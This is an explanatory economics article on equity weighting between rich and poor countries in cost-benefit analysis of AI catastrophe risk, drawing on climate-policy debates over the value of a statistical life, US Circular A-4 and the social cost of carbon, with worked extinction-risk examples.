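# Equity weighting between rich and poor countries in cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe risk

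## What equity weights are and how they enter a decision about AI risk

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard economic method for judging a public project. The analyst puts a money value on everything people stand to gain or lose, adds up the values, and recommends the project if the total is positive. Since the 1990s economists have applied the method to climate change, where the winners and losers often live in different countries and have very different incomes.

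Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make some countries much richer, but it may also cause a catastrophe that kills people in every country, including those that gained little of the new wealth. A global analysis of these gains and losses can count a dollar the same whoever gets it, or it can use equity weights, which are multipliers that make a dollar count for more when it goes to someone poorer. The choice changes the acceptable risk, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which an AI project still passes a cost-benefit test.

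### The weight formula

The case for weighting rests on diminishing marginal utility. Utility is the economist's word for how well off a person is, and the marginal utility of income is the difference one more dollar makes. That difference shrinks as income rises: $100 matters a great deal to a subsistence farmer and hardly at all to a surgeon. Economists describe the rate of shrinkage with a single number, η (the Greek letter eta), and the equity weight follows from it:

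weight = (income / reference income)^(−η)

The reference income is the income at which the weight equals one, and choosing it amounts to choosing a unit. In a simple example from Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), a person on $50,000 gets twice the weight of a person on $100,000 when η = 1. At η = 2 the ratio would be four, and at η = 0 everyone's weight is one, so the analysis is unweighted.

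The formula comes from imagining a decision maker, the global social planner, who adds up the utility of everyone in the world and picks the option with the largest total. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, start from such a total and give each person the utility function c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption (at η = 1 it becomes the logarithm of c). The slope of that function is c^(−η), so a person's weight is the slope at their income divided by the slope at the reference income.

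*From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, 2025) reports that estimates of η for rich countries often fall between 1 and 2. US government guidance from 2023 proposed 1.4, and Groom and Maddison suggested 1.5 for Britain. There are far fewer studies of poorer countries, where the weights have the most effect. Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo used surveys of well-being and put η close to 1 in most countries, rich or poor, while Bergstrom and Dodds inferred 1.6 from schooling decisions in rural Mexico. Because η is an exponent, even modest differences between estimates change the weights a lot. For someone on a tenth of the reference income, the weight is 10 at η = 1, about 32 at η = 1.5 and 100 at η = 2.

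Better data would not entirely settle which weights to use. Economists usually infer η from people's behaviour, such as how much they avoid risk, but Anthoff and colleagues point out that a society's aversion to inequality does not logically have to match that figure. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a report from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, recommends capping weights at 5, because otherwise effects on the very poor could far outweigh effects on everybody else. Its author concedes that the cap is arbitrary but argues that economists know little about marginal utility at incomes outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year. Most of the world's people have incomes below that range, so a global analysis of AI has to set many of its weights with little evidence.

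### Putting deaths into the sum

Economists value a reduction in the risk of death by what people will pay for it. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is each person's payment divided by the reduction in their risk, here $10 million. American policymakers use roughly this figure. Jones applies it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head.

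Poor people can afford to pay less for safety, however much they value their lives. The value of a statistical life (VSL) therefore rises with income, and an unweighted total counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss. Equity weights counteract this because they apply to deaths as well as to money. In the formulas of Ferranna and colleagues, the analyst multiplies each group's reduction in death risk by its VSL, subtracts what each person in the group pays, and multiplies the result by the number of people in the group. Conventional analysis then adds up the groups' results, while weighted analysis multiplies each result by the group's weight before adding them.

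This works only if the formula uses the group's own VSL. Many studies use one average VSL for everybody, and an analyst who added equity weights to that would adjust for poverty twice. Ferranna and colleagues therefore tell practitioners to make the VSL vary with income before applying any weights.

### The case for leaving the weights out

The rationale for unweighted analysis goes back to 1939 and the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Many of their colleagues held that nobody can scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) likened the difficulty to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set over another. He wrote that equal weights "are just one possible system of weights",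 so he did not share the view that the unweighted sum is neutral.

Kaldor got around the problem by asking whether the people who gain from a change could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test. Kaldor's example, as *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law recounts, was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. The test doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Kaldor considered whether the landlords should receive any to be "a political question". Adding up unweighted dollars is one way to run the test, since a positive total suggests that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers.

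Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can contradict itself, favouring a move from one situation to another and then favouring the move back. In 1974 Robin Boadway found a related flaw in adding up people's money valuations. Both problems arise when relative prices change. Cost-benefit studies normally assume that they don't, which is reasonable for a bridge but odd for a technology that might transform most of the economy.

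The more familiar objection is that compensation is, as Prest and colleagues put it, "rare in practice". Human extinction adds another difficulty because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it would have to come beforehand, as a fee for bearing the risk.

### Two groups and a small project

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice. The example and its arithmetic are original to this text, except for the utility function, which is the logarithmic case in the model of growth and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

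For every rich person consuming 1 unit a year (about $40,000, the American average), there are four poor people consuming 0.1 units each (about $4,000). A living person's utility is 6 + ln(consumption), and the utility of being dead is 0. The 6 is based on the American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, this makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of average American consumption. Logarithmic utility means η = 1, so with the rich person's income as the reference, the rich person's weight is 1 and each poor person's weight is 10.

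Suppose an AI project adds 0.01 to total consumption every year but carries some probability of killing all five people at the outset. The extra consumption and the utility lost if they die both recur every year, so the length of the future cancels and we can compare the figures for a single year. The project passes the cost-benefit test if the sum of the weighted gains exceeds the probability of killing everyone multiplied by the sum of the utilities lost.

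The rich person's utility is 6 + ln(1) = 6, and each poor person's is 6 + ln(0.1), or about 3.70. The catastrophe therefore destroys 6 + (4 × 3.70) in total utility, or 20.79 when calculated from the unrounded values.

If the rich person receives the whole gain, its weighted value is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Dividing by 20.79 gives an acceptable risk of 0.048%. If the four poor people share the gain, its weighted value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the acceptable risk is 0.48%, ten times as high.

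The unweighted version measures the value of the lives in money. With logarithmic utility, the money value of a year of life is its utility multiplied by the person's consumption, which gives 6 for the rich person and 3.70 × 0.1 = 0.37 for each poor person. The five lives total 7.48, and 0.01 divided by 7.48 is 0.134%, regardless of who receives the gain.

| Who receives the gain | Acceptable risk, unweighted | Acceptable risk, weighted |
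|---|---|---|
| The rich person | 0.134% | 0.048% |
| The four poor people | 0.134% | 0.48% |

Equity weights can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. They count poor people's deaths more heavily, which lowers it, and also their gains, which raises it. The two effects cancel when the poor receive about 20% of the gain, because their lives make up about 20% of the unweighted loss (1.48 out of 7.48). If the poor receive a larger share, the weights raise the acceptable risk, and if they receive a smaller one, the weights lower it.

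Suppose the actual risk is 0.1% and the rich person receives all the gains. The project passes the unweighted test and fails the weighted one. The rich person gains 0.01 and bears a risk worth 0.006 in money, which leaves 0.004. The poor bear a risk they would accept for a total of about 0.0015. If the rich person paid them that amount, the project would pass the weighted test too, so at this level of risk the two tests disagree only because the poor are not compensated.

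Weighting can also approve a project that the rich person would reject even if offered all the proceeds. Suppose the poor receive the gain and the risk is 0.3%. The project now passes the weighted test, although the rich person gets nothing and bears a risk worth 0.018 in money, nearly twice the entire gain. Someone who thinks consent matters more than total utility will object, and the only defense of the weighted result is that the poor need the money more.

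Even with equity weights, a poor person's death counts for less than a rich person's (3.70 against 6 in this example), because the utility function assigns less value to a year lived on less consumption.

Applying Equitable Growth's cap of 5 to the weight on poor people, for both gains and deaths, changes the weighted results to 0.075% and 0.37%. They then differ by a factor of five rather than ten, and the unweighted figure still lies between them.

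The size of the project matters more. Anthoff and colleagues warn that calculations of this kind hold for marginal changes but are likely to fail for large ones. For a gain of 0.01 to the poor, the error is trivial: calculating the acceptable risk directly from utilities gives 0.47%, while the weights give 0.48%. If AI doubled every poor person's consumption, the weights would put the acceptable risk at 19%, while the direct calculation gives about 12%. The weighted figure is too high because it doesn't account for each extra dollar being worth less as the poor get richer, or for the catastrophe also destroying the new gains. For the growth people expect from advanced AI, the planner should compare utilities directly instead of using weights.

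### From climate economics to AI

Equity weights are older than climate economics. Yamaguchi (2013), in *Discounting, Distribution and Disaggregation*, traces them back at least to a 1972 treatment of project appraisal by Dasgupta and co-authors, and describes how the Kaldor–Hicks test then nearly eliminated them from standard practice. Climate change brought them back because compensating everyone whom warming harms, now and in the future, would be very costly or unrealistic.

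Two papers from the 1990s did most to revive equity weights. Azar and Sterner (2017), in *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming*, a 1996 paper reprinted as a book chapter, assumed logarithmic utility and damage equal to 1.5% of income in rich and poor countries alike. They estimated the cost of emitting a ton of carbon at $260 to $590, about 50 to 100 times William Nordhaus's estimate. Part of the difference arose because they also gave future people's well-being the same importance as present people's and used a more accurate model of the carbon cycle. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce published the second paper in 1997. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, credit it with introducing equity weights into the discussion of international climate policy. In its simplest form, its method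 multiplies each country's damage by (world average consumption / that country's consumption)^η and adds the results. Azar and Sterner used the rich as their reference, while Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce used the world average, but Azar later showed that the two approaches are equivalent.

Anthoff and Tol criticized the British government and the European Commission for adopting weighted climate estimates. The derivation of the weights assumes a planner for the whole world, but these bodies answer to their own citizens. They also avoided such weights in domestic policy, so the same illness could be valued differently depending on whether climate change or air pollution caused it. This criticism also applies to AI, because no global planner will decide whether to build a dangerous system. A weighted total can still show whether the gamble is good for the world's people as a whole, but it is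 a poor guide to what any particular government will choose.

Economic models of AI catastrophe have mostly avoided the issue by assuming that everyone is alike. The planner in Jones's model adds up the utility of N identical people, and N drops out of the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also computes welfare from a single path of consumption. In one case, where AI raises growth to 30% a year and η is 1.5, the planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least about 196 years after AI takes over. With a single representative person, whoever bears the risk also collects the gains, so there are no differences in income for equity weights to adjust for.

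*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) divides people into ordinary households and the owners of AI. In its more extreme scenario, household consumption halves if the government transfers nothing. If the government taxes the owners' surplus at 30%, household consumption rises to 3.5 times its old level, even after the losses the tax causes. This shows that the division of the gains can matter as much as their size. But the model deals with financial markets and transfers, and doesn't distinguish between countries at different levels of income.

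Searches of the preprint archive arXiv and the wider web in late 2026 found no study that applies equity weights across countries to an AI catastrophe, though one may exist. For now, anyone who wants to know what such weights would imply has to infer it from climate policy, growth theory and the other fields where people have already debated them.

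## The 1995 climate panel dispute over pricing deaths by national income

In the two-group example, an unweighted analysis values a year of a rich person's life about sixteen times as highly as a year of a poor person's life (6 versus 0.37). In 1995, economists working for the United Nations proposed a ratio nearly that large for real countries, and several governments rejected it.

The economists were writing about the social costs of global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. They put the VSL at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, as Fred Pearce (1995) reported in the New Scientist article *Global row over value of human life*. The figures reflected what people in each place were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death.

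India complained first. Before a climate conference in Berlin that April, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". In Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the economists' work. They wanted every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. People in rich countries also criticized the calculations. Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called them "ludicrous", according to The Independent.

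Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, made the most specific objections. Meyer read the chapter as putting the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%. Because those figures were so close, the price put on poor people's deaths could determine whether the world should act at all. Meyer also pointed out that the economists assumed poor countries would stay poor when they valued lives, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed the same countries would get richer. As people in those countries got richer, they would pay more for safety, so their future deaths should have counted for more.

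David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He argued that an average value would barely change the overall conclusions and that there was no scientific basis for applying the rich-country value to everybody. He also denied that the chapter was an argument for doing nothing.

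The published text was a compromise. The IPCC wrote in its *Summary for Policymakers* that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and described two alternatives. Using a global average value for every life could leave total damage unchanged while raising the developing world's share of it. Using the rich-country value for every life would increase total damage several times over. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the revised summary, the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. The published wording is more careful, and the result depends on which equal value the analyst uses.

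Pearce's claim about averages holds only if deaths are spread across countries in proportion to population. If two countries have equal populations and VSLs of $1.5 million and $100,000, the average VSL is $800,000. When ten people die in each country, the total is $16 million with either the separate values or the average. When all twenty deaths occur in the poor country, the total is $2 million with the separate values but still $16 million with the average. Proportional deaths are doubtful for climate change but true by definition for human extinction.

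### Why VSL rises with income

The gap between countries follows from how economists define VSL. Let u be the utility of being alive, with death at 0, and let u′ be the marginal utility of money. Cutting someone's risk of death by a small amount Δp raises their expected utility by Δp × u, and paying m dollars for it lowers their utility by m × u′. The most they would pay is the m that makes these two amounts equal, so the VSL, m/Δp, equals u/u′. Richer people have a higher u and a lower u′, both of which raise their VSL.

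Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, report that the average American would pay about $960, or 1.7% of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. In a poor country, that sum could be most or all of a person's annual income.

How fast VSL rises with income matters for equity weighting. Economists measure this by the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, someone with a tenth of another person's income has a tenth of that person's VSL. At 0.5 the fraction is about a third, and at 1.5 it is about a thirtieth.

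Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, drew on 953 estimates from 68 studies of how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. They found that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) was 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Using an elasticity of 1 for other countries, they calculated an average VSL of $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones, a ratio of about 60 to 1 and four times the ratio disputed in Geneva. The low-income figure is an extrapolation. Only 190 of the estimates came from outside the United States, and the poorest countries among them were India and Pakistan.

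US regulators have typically assumed elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 when projecting VSL forward in time. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) wrote in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that such figures "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that someone with a hundredth of the average American income, or about $580 a year, would pay $96 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, a sixth of their annual income.

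High elasticities can make VSL too low. In theory, VSL should be at least as large as the income or consumption a person would lose by dying. At an elasticity of 1.5, the same person's VSL would be about $9,600, or less than 17 years of income, and a young adult can expect to live much longer than that. Hammitt and Robinson therefore suggest using future income or consumption as a floor.

Newer evidence has not changed the central estimate of the income elasticity much. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, analysed 3,870 estimates from 49 countries for *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (2025). Most of the elasticities were 1 or slightly higher, but those for low- and middle-income countries alone ranged from 1.16 to 2.14. In a companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, the OECD advises using 1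 and testing 1.5 for poorer countries. Using 1.5 instead of 1 nearly halves Tanzania's VSL, from about $240,000 to $127,000.

### How the weights cancel the gap

Equity weights fall as income rises, and VSL goes up. Write ε for the income elasticity of VSL and measure income relative to the reference income. VSL is then proportional to income^ε and the weight is income^(−η), so

weighted value of a death ∝ income^(ε − η)

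If ε and η are both 1, the exponent is zero and every death counts equally. If ε is 1 and η is 1.4, the value in the 2023 US guidance, a death at a tenth of the reference income counts 2.5 times as much as a death at the reference income. The table lists this ratio for other values of ε and η.

| Income elasticity of VSL (ε) | Unweighted (η = 0) | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
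| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Under equity weighting, poor people's deaths can count for more or less than rich people's, depending on two numbers that economists usually estimate separately. Both are least certain for the poorest countries.

Equity weights roughly cancel the differences in VSL between rich and poor because VSL is u/u′ and the weight is u′ divided by the marginal utility at the reference income. Multiplying them removes the person's own u′ and leaves u, the utility they would lose by dying, expressed in the reference person's dollars. Any remaining gap between rich and poor is a gap in u. In the two-group example, the income elasticity of VSL averages about 1.2 between the poor person and the rich one, so the poor person's death still counted for less after weighting.

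This result requires the VSL and the weights to come from the same utility function. In practice, an analyst may take η from one set of studies and ε from another, and the weighted value of a death then no longer corresponds to anyone's utility. It is better to choose η and ε together.

### Viscusi's objection to weighting deaths

W. Kip Viscusi, the economist who produced many of the elasticity estimates, reviewed a draft of the US guidance and advised the government to drop its equity weights. American agencies already use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for people of every income. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), Viscusi points out that this alone redistributes a good deal. At an income elasticity of 1, the average VSL is 1.9 times the VSL based on the income of a worker at the 10th percentile of earnings.

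Viscusi argues that putting weights on top of a uniform value would protect people unequally. With η at 1.4, a uniform VSL of $10 million becomes about $47 million for a household on a third of the median income and about $2 million for one on three times the median. A safety rule that saved the first household could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if it cost over twenty times as much as one that saved the second.

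One reply is that analysts shouldn't apply equity weights to a uniform VSL. Ferranna and colleagues warn against this double adjustment, and the final US guidance told agencies to leave a uniform VSL unweighted. The guidance justified that by assuming that ε and η were the same. Viscusi fairly objects that most American estimates of ε are well below the guidance's η of 1.4. If ε is 0.6, correctly weighted deaths at a third of the median income count 2.4 times as much as deaths at the median, so some unequal protection remains even when the analyst follows the right procedure.

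This criticism is weaker against equity weighting in general, because unweighted values that vary with income also protect people unequally. They favour the rich, and the disparity is far larger between countries than within them. Viscusi avoids this problem by defending a uniform value, which treats every death alike. However, a uniform value adjusts for poverty when a poor person dies but not when the same person gains or loses money.

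### One value for every life

After the 1995 dispute, the IPCC moved towards a common value for deaths in all countries. Its Working Group III noted in its 2001 report that many analysts found it unacceptable to value deaths differently by country when the whole international community decides the policy. It cited an estimate of about 1 million euros per death for the world average and observed that using averages amounts to applying income weights with η = 1. The IPCC (2007) described this as a recommendation intended to treat all human beings as equal.

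The equivalence is useful, but it applies only to the values the analyst averages. Averaging VSL alone applies equity weights to deaths but not to money. This might be a tolerable shortcut for most climate studies, because deaths make up so much of the damage. In an analysis of AI, however, the money is the benefit side of the decision. A common value per life would count deaths in poor and rich countries equally, but would give a dollar of growth in a poor country no more weight than a dollar anywhere else.

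Poor people's own interests can also count against using a uniform VSL. Shimberg (2023), in *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon*, a senior essay at Yale, recounts Cass Sunstein's point that a uniform VSL can impose a "forced exchange". If a government requires safer cars using an average VSL and drivers bear the cost, poorer drivers have to buy more safety than they want at that price. The objection doesn't apply when somebody else pays. For AI, its force depends on what poor countries would lose through caution. They would gain safety while giving up little if slowing AI down mainly means that rich countries forgo some growth, but not if it also delays growth or medicines that poor countries badly need.

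Despite the IPCC's shift, the value of a statistical life (VSL) used in analysis still normally differs by country. The OECD recommends this as the default, but allows that a single value may suit a closely linked group of countries, such as the European Union, or a policy on climate change. It estimates the average VSL at $2.7 million worldwide and $8.5 million in the United States. It omits equity weights because it sees no agreement on whether or how to use them.

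In 2022, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide from $51 to $190. According to Shimberg, this was the first official US estimate to put an explicit value on deaths from warming, and those deaths were the largest part of the damage. For deaths in other countries, the EPA scaled the value of a statistical life to national income, so deaths in poorer countries counted for less. Within the US, it used the same value for Mississippi as for richer Connecticut.

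Shimberg recalculated the damage with a single global average VSL and got $380 a ton, twice the EPA's figure. Some of the increase came from using a different model of heat deaths. But a higher figure is what one would expect if most of the deaths occur in poorer countries, and it counts against David Pearce's view that using an average would make little difference.

### When the catastrophe kills everyone

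Deaths from human extinction are exactly proportional to population, so the two-group example gives a different answer for extinction than for climate change. As before, an AI project adds 0.01 to total consumption and might kill all five people.

| How the analyst values deaths and gains | Acceptable risk if the rich person gains | Acceptable risk if the poor gain |
|---|---|---|
| Income-based VSL, no weights | 0.134% | 0.134% |
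| World-average VSL for everyone, no weights | 0.134% | 0.134% |
| Rich-country VSL for everyone, no weights | 0.033% | 0.033% |
| Income-based VSL, weights with η = 1 | 0.048% | 0.48% |
| Income-based VSL, weights with η = 1.4 | 0.023% | 0.58% |

Replacing income-based values with the world average leaves the total value of the five lives at 7.48. A government that adopted a global average to show respect for poor people's lives would therefore accept the same risk of extinction as before.

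The rule that the Geneva delegates preferred, which uses the rich person's value for everyone, makes the lives worth 30 and cuts the acceptable risk to a quarter of its former level. When the rich person takes all the gains, this risk level is fairly close to the weighted result with η = 1, and either rule would stop a project with a 0.1% risk.

The two rules give different results when the gains go to the poor. At the same 0.1% risk, each poor person would receive about seven times what they would pay to avoid the danger. The project easily passes under the weighted analysis but fails under the rich-country VSL, because that rule applies the rich-country value to poor people's lives but gives no extra weight to their gains.

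## The US social cost of carbon and the choice of reference income

In November 2023 the US government allowed its agencies to use equity weights in cost-benefit analysis, which it had never done before. It withdrew the permission early in 2025. In the meantime, four economists calculated that the weights would raise the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

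The result is easy to misuse because the size of the increase depends on the reference income. A low enough reference income would have turned the increase into a decrease without changing which policies were worth adopting. The same would be true of an equity-weighted cost of human extinction.

### What the guidance allowed

The permission came in a revision of Circular A-4, the document in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse proposed regulations. OMB used the standard weight formula with median incomes:

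weight = (median income of the group / US median income)^(−1.4)

OMB chose an η of 1.4 after reviewing evidence on how people treat risk and the future. With that value, a group on half the US median income gets a weight of 2.6, and a group on twice the median gets 0.38. According to Prest and colleagues, agencies did not have to use the weights, but any agency that did had to apply them to all the costs and benefits in its analysis. It could present the weighted total as its main result or as a check on an unweighted one.

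Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a single weighted total mixes up whether a regulation is worth its cost with whether the right people benefit. Cordes, one of eight outside reviewers of OMB's draft, wanted agencies to give the unweighted result first, so that readers could see what the weights had changed. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, raises a more practical worry. Agencies often ignored the existing guidance, and many of their analyses left out who gains and who loses, which an agency needs to know before it can apply weights.

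*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Xie) records that OMB kept the weights in the final version. On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which instructed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The White House list of OMB memoranda dates the formal rescission to February 12. In April, OMB director Vought also revoked the companion guidance on federal spending, which contained the same weights, and restored a 1992 text through *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

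Under the 2003 guidance, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and report effects on other countries separately. An American agency that followed it when analysing an AI project would therefore leave most of the deaths from a global catastrophe out of its main result.

### The eightfold increase

Prest and colleagues used the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), one of three models behind the official US estimate of $190 a ton. GIVE projects population, economic growth and emissions, then estimates the resulting warming and the cost of the damage in each region. Running the model with and without an extra ton of carbon dioxide gives the cost of that ton, which is $185 without equity weights.

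In that unweighted version, heat deaths account for 49% of the damage and farming losses for 45%, according to *Handbuch Umweltkosten*, a handbook from Germany's environment agency (Eser, Matthey and Bünger 2025). Most of the harm from warming occurs in countries with lower incomes than the United States.

Prest and colleagues gave each country a weight based on its income, with US income as the reference. A country with a third of US income gets a weight of nearly 5. When a regulation affects only Americans, the weights partly offset one another because half of Americans have incomes above the median and half below. Worldwide, the weights offset one another little because the US median income is above the 90th percentile of the global distribution, so more than nine people in ten get a weight above one.

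With η at 1.4, these weights multiply the social cost of carbon by nearly 8. Values of η between 1 and 1.5 multiply it by roughly 4 to 10, and a value of 2 by more than 25. The increase in the official estimate from $51 to $190, which came mainly from cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2%, caused a good deal more public argument than the weights have.

The dollar figure also depends on the pure rate of time preference, which is the rate at which an analyst discounts well-being simply because it comes later. With η at 1.4, the weighted cost is about $400 a ton if that rate is 1.5% a year and more than $1,300 if it is 0.1%. The multiplier is almost the same in both cases.

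### Why raising η can also lower the figure

As η rises, the weighted cost of carbon first falls and then climbs, even though equity weights get larger. Prest and colleagues explain this U shape by the three roles that η plays in the model.

One role is aversion to risk: a higher η gives more importance to outcomes in which people end up poor. Another is discounting. Future people will probably be richer than we are, so a dollar will matter less to them. Economists express this with the formula

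discount rate = pure rate of time preference + η × growth rate

Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year and the pure rate of time preference is 0.1%. Damage of $100 a century from now then counts as about $90 today if η is 0, but only about $12.50 if η is 1. The remaining role of η is to set the equity weights, which has the opposite effect. Discounting has the larger effect at low values of η, but the weights overtake it at higher values because they grow exponentially with η.

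Prest and colleagues calculated the cost of carbon with and without equity weights, keeping η for risk and discounting the same, to measure the effect of the weights alone. The factor of nearly 8 is the ratio of the two results.

The weights also shrink as incomes grow, because they compare a country's future income with American income today. If a country with a third of US income grows at 2% a year, it reaches today's American level in about 55 years, and its weight falls from nearly 5 to 1. If AI raised its growth to 10% a year, it would reach that level in less than 12 years. An analyst who kept using today's weights would overstate the value of later gains.

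*Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) argues against using one number for attitudes to inequality both between countries and between generations. No theory requires the two to be equal, and studies that try to measure them get very different values.

Their method uses one number for inequality between countries and another for inequality between generations. They use the first to find, for each year, the level of consumption that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. In the two-group example, average consumption is 0.28, but with logarithmic utility an equal world at 0.16 would be just as good. They then use the second number to add up these levels over time. The result is the usual equity-weighted one if the two numbers are the same, and unweighted if the number for inequality between countries is zero.

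In Anthoff and Emmerling's central estimate, weighting raises the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 2.5 from an American perspective. That is much less than 8, but some of the gap may be because they used older climate models than GIVE.

The same choice arises with AI. η determines both how quickly extra wealth loses value if AI makes everybody much richer and how much more a gain matters in a poor country than in a rich one. A single η ties these judgments together, but someone could reasonably hold a strong view about one and a weak view about the other.

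### The same damage at different reference incomes

The reference income affects the published figures even more than η does. *Equity is more important for the social cost of methane than climate uncertainty*, a 2021 study, puts the average unweighted cost of a ton of methane at $933 in a high-emissions scenario. The equity-weighted cost is $8,290 for the United States and $134 for sub-Saharan Africa.

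Both figures measure the same worldwide damage. The ton of methane does as much harm to human welfare as taking $8,290 from Americans on average incomes, or $134 from people on average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa. The African figure is lower because losing a dollar hurts a poorer person more. It is also far below the unweighted $933, so someone who saw only the African figure might conclude that equity weighting makes methane less of a problem.

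Anthoff and colleagues found a similar spread for carbon dioxide. Their estimates differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region.

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended equity weights since 2007 and publishes official equity-weighted values for carbon dioxide emissions. Its handbook *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives a value of €990 for a ton emitted in 2025 with a pure rate of time preference of 0%, which counts future well-being as much as present well-being, and €345 with a rate of 1%. These values rise to €1,240 and €485 by 2050. They come from an adapted version of GIVE that uses German income as the reference, so the agency values damage everywhere as if everyone were as rich as Germans.

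Eser and colleagues justify the weights with the familiar argument that emitters are unlikely to compensate the people they harm. The handbook's worked example corresponds to η = 1, and its weights do not account for income differences within Germany.

### Why the reference cannot change a decision

Write y for a person's income, x for that person's gain or loss in dollars, and R for the reference income. The weighted total is the sum over everybody of

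(y / R)^(−η) × x = R^η × y^(−η) × x

R^η is the same for everyone, so it multiplies the entire total. It is also positive, so it can make the total larger or smaller but can't turn a net gain into a net loss. It also can't change which of two projects is better, or the ratio of benefits to costs. Prest and colleagues call the choice of reference "analogous to a unit choice".

Anthoff and colleagues report that introducing equity weights can change the sign of the social cost of carbon. Suppose warming brings a rich country benefits of $10 and a poor country losses of $4. The unweighted total is a gain of $6. If the poor country has a tenth of the rich country's income and η is 1, the weighted total is a loss of $30 at the rich reference and $3 at the poor one, so the choice of reference affects only the size of the loss.

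All this assumes that the analyst weights everything in the same way. It would be a mistake to compare a weighted damage with an unweighted cost. This mistake would be easy to make with the social cost of carbon, because one group of experts estimates it and other people use it in their own calculations.

Suppose a regulation costs $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevents, and the weighted damage from a ton is $1,300. If Americans on the median income pay, their weight is 1, so the weighted cost is also $500 and the regulation passes. If the people who pay have a third of that income, the weighted cost is about $2,300 and the regulation fails. An analyst who compared the weighted damage with the unweighted cost would approve it in both cases.

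An unweighted cost is therefore correct only when the people paying it have the reference income. The German €990 can sensibly be compared with costs that fall on average Germans. Eser and colleagues advise adjusting their values to local income for use in other countries. With η = 1, a country with a tenth of Germany's income would use €99. Poorer countries would then spend less per ton on preventing emissions, because each euro they spend is a greater sacrifice.

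This gives readers a simple check. If a different reference income would change the recommendation, the analyst has failed to weight something.

### Extinction at two reference incomes

In the two-group example, the project adds 0.01 to total consumption each year but may kill all five people. The table shows the gains and losses for one year, with η = 1.

| | Unweighted | Weighted, rich person as reference | Weighted, poor person as reference |
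|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if everyone dies | 7.48 | 20.79 | 2.08 |
| Gain if the rich person receives it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Gain if the poor receive it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Acceptable risk if the rich person gains | 0.134% | 0.048% | 0.048% |
| Acceptable risk if the poor gain | 0.134% | 0.48% | 0.48% |

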